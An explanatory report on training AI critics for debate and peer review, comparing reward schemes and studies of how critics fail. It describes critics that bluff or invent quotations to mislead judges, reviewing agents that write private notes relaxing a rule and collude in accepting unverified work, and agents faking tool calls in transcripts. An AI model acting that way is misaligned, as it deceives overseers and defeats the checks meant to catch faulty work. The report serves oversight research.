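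As in Google DeepMind's work, the proposer could still improve as long as right solutions earned more reward than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, training favours right solutions even though the judge rejects most of them. But the difference in reward is only a quarter of what it would be with a judge that accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones.

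These results come from one run of each setup, with a single random seed. The team also put more effort into improving the prompts for debate than for consultancy. It did not compare the trained critic with a fixed one, so the experiment cannot show whether training the critic helped.

### Why this judge deteriorated faster

Kenton and colleagues also ended up with a critic that nearly always objected and often bluffed, but their judge stayed reliable for much longer when it had a critic. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

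Kenton and colleagues emphasise task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems before training, and they think this is why the other team limited its responses to 768 tokens. Their own proposer had more to learn because it started slightly below the judge, which solved about 67% of their problems. Elasky and colleagues had the same problem with four other sets of tasks, which their models had already mastered.

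An easy task also gives the critic more practice at misleading the judge than at finding real errors. If 90% of solutions are right, even a critic that finds every error has a real flaw to point out in only one debate in ten. In the other nine, it can win only by misleading the judge. On a harder task, where half the solutions are wrong, the critic can win by finding real errors much more often.

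The critic's length limits may matter too. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens, which is well over 500 English words and several times the limit that Kenton and colleagues needed to keep their critic from overwhelming the judge. But the same limit applied to its private reasoning, whereas the critic at Google DeepMind could reason at any length. The Qwen critic could therefore make a long accusation but had relatively little room to find an error first.

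The weaker judge probably contributed as well. In the Qwen team's comparison, the stronger judge also declined, but later, so a better judge may delay the problem without solving it. The team blames the game itself, in which the critic is rewarded for every rejection, fair or not, and speaks last. In the longer debates that helped Google DeepMind's weakened judge, the proposer spoke last.

The Qwen team suggests making both players submit their final statements at the same time, so that the critic can't save its attack until the proposer can no longer reply. It also suggests penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. This would discourage the critic from bluffing, but only if the judge can tell a sound defence from a merely persuasive one.

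## Critics rewarded for being right

Bluffing helps a critic only if the judge might believe it. If the critic's reward instead depends on a reliable check of the answer, bluffing doesn't help. Suppose the critic gets 1 point when its verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. If it estimates a 20% chance that an answer is wrong, objecting earns 0.2 points on average and agreeing earns 0.8. So the critic does best by objecting only when it estimates that an error is more likely than not.

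When most answers are right, a critic can do well under this reward by always agreeing, just as it can under accuracy. Weighting the verdicts corrects this. If p is the share of wrong answers, the critic receives 1/p for objecting to a wrong answer and 1/(1 − p) for accepting a right one. Its average reward is then h + (1 − f), or 1 + J. A critic that always objects averages 1, as does one that always agrees or tosses a coin.

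The difficulty is finding someone or something that knows the truth. Researchers have used human reviewers, answer keys and automatic checks.

### Human reviewers and planted bugs

In an early study of model-written critiques, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues used no reward. They trained OpenAI language models to imitate human-written critiques, mostly of short summaries. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. With the model's help, people looking for flaws found about 50% more flaws. When the summary was deliberately misleading, they found the intended flaw 50% more often.

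This critic always objected because Saunders and colleagues made it critique even perfect summaries. To get its judgment separately, they had the same model estimate the probability that an answer contained a flaw and the probability that a given critique was valid. A user could ask for a critique only when the first probability was high, and discard the critique if the second was low.

Separating the tasks also showed that the model could detect more flaws than it could explain. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap between detection and explanation was shrinking. OpenAI concluded in its summary of the work that models detect some problems that they can't or don't put into words.

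Two years later, another OpenAI team added a reward to the critic's training. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family that reviews code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

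Contractors knew where the bug was, so they could more easily tell whether a critique had found it. Their instructions favoured accurate, concise critiques without nitpicks, so a false objection could lower the critic's reward. To keep the bugs from being too obvious, the team asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much initial training to catch as many.

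### Using length to balance real and invented bugs

Longer critiques caught more bugs but were also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented ones. McAleese and colleagues used length to control this trade-off. For each program, they searched over 28 samples and kept the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of comments

where each comment refers to a quoted passage of the program and λ sets the bonus for an extra comment. Suppose the search produces three critiques with these scores:

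| Comments in the critique | Reward-model score | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 0.15 | Total if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.3 |

The search keeps the shortest critique when λ is 0, the middle one when λ is 0.15, and the longest when λ is 0.3. The team tried four settings and usually used one that gave about four comments per critique.

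Raising λ tends to raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. It doesn't make the critic better at telling real bugs from imaginary ones, so the best setting depends on who reads the critique. A longer critique suits a reader who can dismiss false comments. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments. Together, the contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

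Most of the programs in the training data contained a planted bug, so the critic had little practice at leaving sound code alone. The team had also tried training on unaltered programs, but contractors agreed less about which critiques were better, and the resulting critics were worse.

### Why a better second answer is not enough

A computer can check answers to mathematics problems against an answer key, without human reviewers. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used these checks to train critics that help a proposer revise its work. The proposer writes a solution, the critic judges and comments on it, and the proposer writes a second solution. There is no separate judge, and the proposer stays fixed while the critic is trained.

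The obvious reward for a critic is 1 point if the second solution is right. Xi and colleagues tested this reward and two variants on school mathematics problems, using a model with 3 billion parameters. One variant rewarded the change in correctness from the first solution to the second. The other gave 1 point for turning a wrong solution into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right solution right, and nothing if the second solution was wrong.

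The first two rewards made the critic too cautious. It spoiled fewer right solutions but did not get much better at fixing wrong ones. The third made it too aggressive. It fixed more wrong solutions but still spoiled right ones. Each reward made the critic better at judging either right solutions or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

The difference follows from the payoffs. The first two rewards create the same incentive, because the critic can't change whether the first solution was right. Suppose that an objection leads the proposer to fix a wrong solution 20% of the time and to spoil a right one 20% of the time. If the critic thinks the solution is wrong with probability q, objecting changes its average reward by

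first two rewards: 0.2q − 0.2(1 − q)

third reward: 0.2q − 0.04(1 − q)

A critic therefore gains from objecting under the first two rewards only if q is above 1/2, but under the third it gains whenever q is above 1/6.

None of these rewards depends on whether the critic's verdict is correct. A critic that calls a right solution wrong can still earn the full amount if the proposer keeps its answer, and one that identifies a real error can earn nothing because the proposer fails to fix it. Xi and colleagues suggest that these rewards encourage useful feedback but neglect the critic's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

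Their method, Critique-RL, therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a point only if its verdict matches the answer key. In the second, it earns a point if the proposer's second solution is right, plus a smaller reward for a correct verdict. A penalty also discourages the critic from drifting far from the model the first stage produced. A false objection now lowers the critic's reward even if the proposer ignores it. The size of the reduction is unclear because the paper gives the verdict's weight as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another.

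Xi and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table shows results on MATH and on AQuA, a multiple-choice test.

| Training | MATH: second solution right | MATH: verdict right | AQuA: second solution right | AQuA: verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
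| Both, but with no verdict reward or drift penalty in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |

On AQuA, exactly half of the proposer's first solutions were right, so J is twice the accuracy of the verdicts, minus one. Before reinforcement learning, when the critic had only learned to imitate example critiques, its J was 0.24. The first stage raised this to 0.36, and the full second stage raised it to 0.40. Without the verdict reward and drift penalty, the second stage lowered J to 0.23, which undid the first stage's gain. The differences in the proposer's accuracy are less certain, because AQuA's test set has only 254 questions.

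On MATH, only 37% of the first solutions were right, so a critic that always objected would have had 63% verdict accuracy. The critic trained only by imitation did barely better, at 66.5%. After both training stages, the critic scored 82.8%, about 20 points more than always objecting would have.

### A critic that must name a flaw to check

An answer key doesn't help when an answer has to meet more requirements than anyone can list. A biography may contain dozens of factual claims, and a program may have to handle endless possible inputs. In *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic names the requirement that the answer seems most likely to violate. An external program, called the validator, checks whether the answer meets it.

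If the flaw the critic names is real, the critic earns 1 point and the proposer earns nothing. Otherwise, the proposer gets the point. An answer meets every requirement only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so one check by a perfect critic would be as strict as checking every requirement.

The payoff is zero-sum, as in debate, and the critic must always object, so its stance has a J of zero. Unlike a debate judge, the validator can't be swayed by eloquence. For a biography, it checks whether the claim appears in the text and whether Wikipedia supports it. A critic therefore can't win by inventing a quotation, which the critic trained against DeepMind's weakened judge learned to do.

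False objections remained common but did little harm. Late in training on biographies, about 60% of the claims the critic picked were true, and the proposer still earned its point for each. Missed errors are more of a problem, because if a biography contains three false claims and the critic picks a true one, the proposer earns the same reward as for a perfect biography.

Even so, RLAC raised the share of correct claims from 65% to 89% in eight-sentence biographies written by a model with 8 billion parameters. A method that checked every claim reached 87% and needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. On programming benchmarks, RLAC raised one model's average score from 50.8 to 53.2. Training on a fixed set of tests raised it to 52.3, with about 40 times as many test runs.

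In a version with a smaller model, Wu and colleagues also replaced the validator's rulings with random ones. The share of correct claims fell from 61.9% before training to 60.7% after. The design depends on a reliable validator, because an adversarial critic can't make up for unreliable rulings.

In another version, they froze the critic so that it could not learn. The share of correct claims was slightly higher (82.5%, against 81.7% with a learning critic), but only because the proposer wrote less. It made 17.8 correct claims per biography, compared with 21.6 with a learning critic and 19.6 before training. On programming problems, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. Kenton and colleagues had also found frozen critics inadequate, but with a language model as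 the judge; here the frozen critic fell behind the proposer even with an external check.

### Extra credit for correcting a consensus

A critic that sees several proposed answers can often be right by copying one of them. In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) tried to reward critics for improving on the proposers' answers instead. Three small models each answer a mathematics question. Three critics then read all the answers and write their own, and the answer key determines which are right. There is no judge, and a critic objects by giving a different answer.

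The signal that trains each critic is

2 × (1 if the critic is right, otherwise 0, minus the share of proposers that are right) + a length adjustment

Without the length adjustment, a critic gets 2 points for being right when all three proposers are wrong. When all three are right, it gets 0 for agreeing with them and −2 for a wrong answer. Pulici and colleagues call this a counterfactual advantage because it compares the critic's result with what the proposers achieved without it. The length adjustment favours short answers and is never positive for a wrong one.

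The formula may change less than this suggests. A right answer earns 2 points more than a wrong one, however many proposers were right. In basic reinforcement learning of this kind, subtracting a number that the critic's answer cannot affect changes the noise in training but not its average direction. Practical algorithms depart somewhat from this theory, so the formula could still have an effect.

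The counterfactual term improved accuracy slightly at most. Across five sets of problems, accuracy averaged 41.9% with the term and 41.1% without it, a difference that may be due to chance. The original model scored 39.9% when copies of it filled all six roles.

Pulici and colleagues put more weight on how often critics corrected the proposers' consensus. Their critic did so on 19.6% of questions, more than any other model they tested. But another model reached 19.3% without training as a critic, and its overall accuracy was only 39.4%. The measure counts the wrong answers critics fix but not the right answers they spoil, so a critic could score well by disagreeing often, without being better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

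### Knowing the truth and convincing a judge

A critic in a debate has to reach the right verdict and get the judge to accept it. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these two abilities separately. They collected solutions from a fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used the correct answers to train two versions of the critic. They rewarded one version for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong, and the other when the weaker judge reached the correct verdict after reading its critique.

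The first critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including those to new problems. The second improved only slowly. The two rewards measure different things, so their values can't be compared directly, and the team did not study the transcripts in detail. But the result suggests that a critic that can recognise a wrong solution may still struggle to get the judge to reject it.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to provide a clear signal, or may have changed its answer too rarely. Either would slow learning. Suppose the judge votes eight times, and a good critique raises the chance that each vote is correct from 78% to 80%. Training would need about 400 good and 400 bad critiques before the difference in the judge's accuracy reached twice its standard error. If a good critique raised the chance to 98%, three of each would be enough. A critic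 rewarded when its own verdict is correct doesn't have this problem, because its reward doesn't depend on the judge.

The second critic also had a harder task than a critic in an ordinary debate, because it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

Saunders and colleagues found a gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it. A critic must also convince the judge, who may not follow or accept even a clear explanation. The DeepMind experiment cannot show whether its critic failed at detecting flaws, explaining them or convincing the judge. If the judge was the obstacle, training a better critic would help little unless the judge also improved or got a tool for checking the critic's claims, such as RLAC's validator.

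A developer could instead drop the judge and use the first critic's verdicts to reward the proposer. That would avoid the problem of persuasion, but the developer would have to trust those verdicts. A proposer trained against them could learn which errors the critic misses, as it could with any fixed judge.

A reward that depends on the truth may still not make the critic's reasons honest. If the critic invents a flaw in a solution that happens to be wrong, and the judge rejects the solution, the critic gets the same reward as if it had found the real error. The verdict reward in Critique-RL has the same problem. Wu and colleagues mostly avoid it because their validator checks the reason itself. McAleese and colleagues partly avoid it because their contractors know where the planted bug is.

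### Does the skill carry over?

Debate is meant for tasks where nobody has the answers. Kenton and colleagues give long summaries, open-ended research and conflicts between values as examples. They add that a developer who had the answers would train the proposer on them instead.

A critic can be worth training even when an answer key is available. In one comparison by Xi and colleagues, training the proposer directly on an answer key raised its accuracy on MATH from 45.7% to 49.8%. Training a critic instead, with the proposer left unchanged, raised the accuracy of the proposer's second attempt to 58.4%. That also beat a majority vote among 12 answers from the directly trained proposer, which reached 56.8%. But this critic had trained on MATH problems. For work without an answer key, the critic has to learn on checkable tasks and then apply the skill to that work.

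CriticGPT provides some evidence that this is possible. OpenAI trained it mostly on code with planted bugs, but when McAleese and colleagues tested it on ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, it helped identify hundreds of errors, even though most of those tasks did not involve code. This count does not show how often the critic also objected to sound answers. *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* also notes that OpenAI trained CriticGPT on quite short answers, and that long, complex tasks would need new methods.

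Model critics' advantage over human reviewers was smaller on natural errors than on planted ones. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for natural errors made by ChatGPT. This may be partly because the planted bugs were harder for people to spot. The natural errors came from cases in which a person had already noticed the problem.

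Xi and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter critic on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions in mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. Neither the questions nor the proposer models had been used in the critic's training. They describe the results as strong generalisation, because the critic's verdicts were right about twice as often as those of critics trained by other methods. If every critique gave a verdict, the published figures also limit the possible values of J.

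| Proposer | Test | Proposer's first answers right | Critic's verdicts right | Best score from always giving the same verdict | Critic's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 84.6% | 93.0% | 84.6% | at least 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | TheoremQA | 21.6% | 51.1% | 78.4% | at most 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 79.1% | 89.2% | 79.1% | at least 0.48 |
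| Qwen2.5-72B | TheoremQA | 21.4% | 46.6% | 78.6% | at most 0.32 |

In the second row, for example, right answers make up 21.6% of the total. If the critic accepted all of them, the rest of its correct verdicts, 29.5% of the total, must be objections to wrong answers. Its hit rate would then be 38% and its false-alarm rate zero. If the critic instead rejected some right answers, it must have caught more wrong ones to reach the same score, but its J would be lower.

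So the critic became less discerning on the new questions with both proposers. The table doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar subjects from the effect of harder questions. The proposer's answers still improved after a critique. With the DeepSeek model, accuracy on TheoremQA rose from 21.6% to 30.4%. But it rose to 29.8% with a critic trained only by imitation, whose verdicts were right 24.4% of the time, so most of the gain didn't depend on the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

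Transfer is harder to test without an answer key. For news summaries, Xi and colleagues used a reward model's scores instead and trained a new critic to predict them. The critic's average error fell from 2.8 points to 1.0 on a ten-point scale, and its advice raised the summaries' scores. But the reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores. If it had scored longer summaries higher regardless of quality, the critic could have learned to do the same, and the results would still have looked like progress.

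The weakest results came from difficult competition mathematics. Xi and colleagues trained another critic on 30,000 questions with answer keys and tested it on AIME 2025, where the proposer was right only 6.7% of the time. Before reinforcement learning, the critic's verdicts were also right 6.7% of the time, the same score it would get by accepting every answer. Afterwards they were right 30.1% of the time, so the critic still accepted at least two thirds of the wrong answers.

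## Critics that accept wrong answers: learned collusion and shared errors

The critic that Xi and colleagues trained probably accepted so many wrong answers because it could not find the errors. A critic can also stop looking for errors because it has benefited from accepting answers before. Luo and colleagues studied how this habit forms in AI agents that review each other's work, and trained a model to resist it.

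Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed a review game in which an agent may accept the other's work only if it comes with its complete log, but the message limit is too short to send the complete log. An agent that follows the rule therefore has to reject everything. Across ten models, agents began accepting each other's work without the log in 94% of runs.

### Why accepting without evidence pays

A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one earns nothing. Let p be the probability that the other agent's work is right. An agent that has no evidence earns, on average,

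accept: 10 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p

reject: 0 × p + 10 × (1 − p) = 10(1 − p)

Accepting therefore earns more points whenever p, the share of work that is right, is above one half. The advantage is 10(2p − 1) points. That comes to 7.4 points when 87% of the work is right, as in this game, and 9.8 points when 99% is right. Agents that are better at their tasks therefore gain more by not insisting on the log.

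Agents reach this conclusion from accurate feedback, often without discussing it. In the published records of the original experiment, 98 of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6 wrote themselves a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without a log. An agent that had been rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 64% of the time after such a note, compared with 11% after other notes. Choosing a more capable model did not help. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest task success of the ten models on Luo and colleagues' comparison sequences, but both agents accepted without the log in 82% of its episodes.

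### Why a penalty for harm is hard to set

An obvious remedy is to charge extra for accepting wrong work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1 point, with an additional penalty λ for accepting work that is wrong. Accepting without evidence still pays more if

p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) > (1 − p) − p

which simplifies to

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The penalty must exceed about 11 points when 87% of the work is right, 36 points when 95% is right and 196 points when 99% is right. To set it, a designer would need to know p, which differs between tasks and changes as the agents train. Very large penalties also make training erratic, because rare mistakes dominate the signal. The penalty that Elasky and colleagues proposed for agreeing on a wrong answer has the same problem, since the appropriate size also depends on how often the proposer is right.

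A penalty that is too large causes the opposite failure, in which the reviewer would object to almost everything. With λ at 200, even a reviewer that has read the whole log should reject the work unless it is more than 99% sure that the work is right.

### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

PROVE, the method that Luo and colleagues developed, makes the training reward depend on whether the log arrived:

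| Complete log received? | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | 1 |
| Yes | Wrong | −1 |
| No | Reject | 0 |
| No | Accept | −1 |

Without the log, rejecting scores one point more than accepting, whatever p is. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than rejecting unread work, so an agent that can judge the work gains by obtaining the log. A simple text comparison checks whether the log arrived, so the agents have no judge to persuade.

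The agents still see the original score during the game. Only the training signal changes, and it covers more than the verdicts. A message earns the average reward of the two verdicts that follow it, which encourages agents to send evidence. A private note earns the reward of the agent's next verdict. An agent's work on its own task earns a reward if it is correct. In a test without the task reward, the agents got worse at their tasks, because the same weights do the work and the reviewing.

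Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each. On ten new sequences of ten episodes each, both agents accepted without the log in 1% of episodes, down from 65% before training. The agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87.0% before training. The change in behaviour held when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit. When a trained agent played with an untrained one, it accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, although its partner did so in 69%.

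Following the rule is not the same as spotting faulty work, however. The published percentages are enough to work out how often the agents rejected wrong and right work, with 200 verdicts in each row:

| Can the agents send the log? | Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Untrained | 0.19 | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| No | Trained | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Yes | Untrained | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
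| Yes | Trained | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

When the log could not get through, training turned a reviewer that accepted most work into one that rejected nearly all of it. The rule requires this, and it keeps faulty work from passing unexamined, but the verdicts of both reviewers are almost no help in telling which work is right. When the agents could send the log, J rose from 0.28 to 0.39. Each figure is based on fewer than 30 pieces of faulty work, so the rise may be due to chance. Trained agents also accepted some faulty work after receiving the complete log, because a reviewer can have the evidence and still miss the fault.

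### A habit can outlast its reward

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used the same game to let pairs of agents fall into the habit of accepting without the log, then tried to break that habit. The models were GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. For each model, Cahyono saved 15 histories at the point where both agents had accepted without the log twice, and resumed every history under different conditions.

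One condition subtracted 10 points for each acceptance without the log. Accepting then earned 10p − 10 points on average and rejecting earned 10 − 10p, so rejecting was better for any p below 1. Yet over the next four episodes, both agents still accepted in 66% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek and 98% with Gemini. Adding a message that named the violation lowered these figures to 19%, 82% and 86%. The penalty did not quickly undo what the agents had learned, but four episodes are too few to show that it would never work.

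Clearing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every history. When Cahyono deleted only the past chat, the private notes or the reasons given for verdicts, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted material. He also removed the original cause by telling the agents they could now send complete logs. When he then planted faulty work, agents with the habit accepted it in 2 of 135 cases.

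### How closely the game resembles debate

The game has no judge, and the agents' interests do not conflict, whereas a zero-sum reward pushes the critic towards objecting. The game is closer to rewarding a critic for matching an answer key, where always agreeing also does well when most answers are right.

A developer without an answer key might instead reward the critic for matching the judge's ruling. The formula still applies, but p becomes the share of answers that the judge accepts, including wrong ones. If the judge accepts 90% of answers, a critic can average 9 points out of 10 by accepting every answer without reading it. A critic rewarded this way would learn to share the judge's mistakes.

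In the game, the agents' weights stay fixed and the habit builds up in their memory, as notes an investigator can read. Training instead stores a critic's habits in its weights, so clearing its transcript between debates would not remove them, and there may be no note that explains them.

### Errors that models share

A critic with good incentives and no such habit will still accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the proposer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how alike two models are with a score that corrects for their accuracy:

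similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on about 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 85%, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. The published version of this measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so it also reflects how confident they are.

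The researchers then asked nine judge models to grade other models' answers without an answer key. Judges passed more answers from models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. A critic that resembles the proposer might be lenient in the same way. The researchers did not test this and named debate as a subject for future work.

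A critic from another company offers limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The figure was about 2 points higher when the models came from the same company, and more than 5 points higher for each increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy.

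Newer measurements mostly agree with those from 2025. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of leading judge models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini judges. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough numerical estimates, and no clear difference between models of the same family and others.

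The size of the effect depends on the task and on how answers are marked. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.43 across models from six laboratories, which fell to 0.21 after a provisional re-marking. If an answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly appear to fail together. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, so some pairs of leading models differ.

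Suppose that the proposer and the critic each get 30% of four-option questions wrong, and the critic objects whenever its own answer differs from the proposer's. If their errors are independent, the critic endorses only 10% of the proposer's wrong answers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.42 and they choose the same option 60% of the time when both are wrong, the critic endorses about 36%. It objects to fewer right answers too, but its J falls from 0.60 to about 0.47.

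Adding more models and taking a vote may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A vote discards a correct minority answer, but a debate could let the dissenting model explain it, if the judge can follow the explanation.

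### Wrong answers that convince other judges

Training can produce wrong answers that many models find convincing. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* used self-play to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that judged its own answers. This raised the judge's pass rate to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The researcher suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep accuracy low.

Judges that had taken no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards:

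| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all must accept | 44% | 55% |

Training had favoured mistakes that looked plausible to the Qwen judge, and these often looked plausible to the other judges too, although the models had not coordinated. When the researcher trained the model to satisfy a panel of three judges at once, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

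Telling the judge to recalculate the answer did little, and the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposer's, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the proposer's answer throughout. If the judge's answer really is independent and it accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by reaching the same wrong answer.

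This result depends on a large gap in ability. The judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own, while the proposer got about 20% right with its reasoning suppressed. On programming problems, answering first made a weak judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Answering first also gives less protection when the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

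*More Convincing, Not More Correct* describes its setting as similar to consultancy and treats debate as a separate mechanism, because an opposing model might point out the error. But a critic that reads the proposer's answer before forming its own view could be misled just as the judge was. Elasky and colleagues reviewed cases where the critic endorsed a wrong answer, and in nearly all of them it had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem. Requiring the critic to write its own answer before reading the proposer's is therefore worth testing, at least on tasks where it can produce one.

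### Matching remedies to causes

A critic may agree with a wrong answer because of a bargain with the proposer, a learned habit or an error it cannot see. The proposed remedies address different causes:

| Remedy | Bargain | Learned habit | Unseen error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic from another family | Little | Little | Partly |
| Separate weights | Little | Partly | Little |
| Hidden reasoning | Partly | No | No |
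| No channel beyond the debate | Yes, if complete | Only a habit kept in memory | No |
| Rewards for evidence | Partly | Yes | Partly |

A critic from another model family mainly helps against shared errors, and the measurements suggest choosing it by the mistakes it makes rather than by who made it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose when few questions with known answers are available. They compared the structure of 38 models' ordinary responses by measuring how well a compression program could shrink two responses together. On ten separate benchmarks, excess agreement on wrong answers was about half as large among the least similar pairs as among the most similar (0.086 against 0.167). They did not test whether choosing dissimilar models improves oversight. A weaker model may make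 different mistakes but still be a poor critic because it makes more of them.

Using a different model for one of the agents does not prevent them from learning to collude. In a test of peer reviewers, Cahyono replaced one colluding agent with a fresh agent of another model and kept the reward in place. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. The main debate experiments by Elasky, Kenton and their colleagues used one model in both roles, so they did not measure the benefit of a critic from another model family. The experiments on collaborative debate did pair different models, but those models also differed in ability.

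**Separate weights** for the proposer and critic stop a habit learned in one role from passing directly into the other. Luo and colleagues observed such spillover when they trained an agent only as a reviewer and its performance on its own tasks also changed. But two copies of one model start with the same blind spots, and rewarding both for agreement would teach them the same habit even if they were trained separately. Kenton and colleagues used critics with separate weights from the proposer, but those critics were frozen and could not learn, so their failure is weak evidence about whether separation helps.

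**Hiding the critic's reasoning** from the proposer removes one way for them to collude. In one debate published by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer seemed to respond to a flaw that the critic had mentioned only in its private reasoning. A proposer that can read this reasoning learns which errors the critic has noticed and decided not to raise. Hiding the reasoning does not stop agents from learning a habit of accepting, as those in the review game did even though their notes were private. The developer should still be able to read the reasoning, because the notes in that game gave early warning that the agents were changing. Kenton and colleagues let their critic reason privately but did not compare private with visible reasoning as a protection against collusion.

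**Removing every channel beyond the debate** prevents the players from arranging a deal elsewhere, though they could still hide signals in their speeches. It also means clearing their memories between debates, which ended collusion in Cahyono's experiment. The debate itself must still leave room for the evidence. In the review game, agents learned to accept on trust because the logs did not fit within the message limit. A strict word limit on critiques could cause a similar problem if the proof required for agreement did not fit. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Cahyono tested these measures on a critic facing a judge.

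**Rewards for evidence** have the most direct support as a remedy for learned habits, but that support comes from studies of agents reviewing each other. Wu and colleagues used a related reward in an adversarial setting, where an outside program checked the flaw that the critic named. Their critic always had to object, so the experiment did not test whether such a reward prevents undue agreement. The equivalent for a critic that is free to agree would be to reward agreement only after a required check, such as running a set of tests, though the critic could still miss an error that the tests do not cover.

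The reward also gives both players a reason to fake the evidence, so they must not be able to tamper with the record of the check. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts. Luo and colleagues suggest digitally signing tool outputs, or keeping logs that agents can add to but not alter. They note that their method does not cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess, which would exclude many questions debate is meant to settle.
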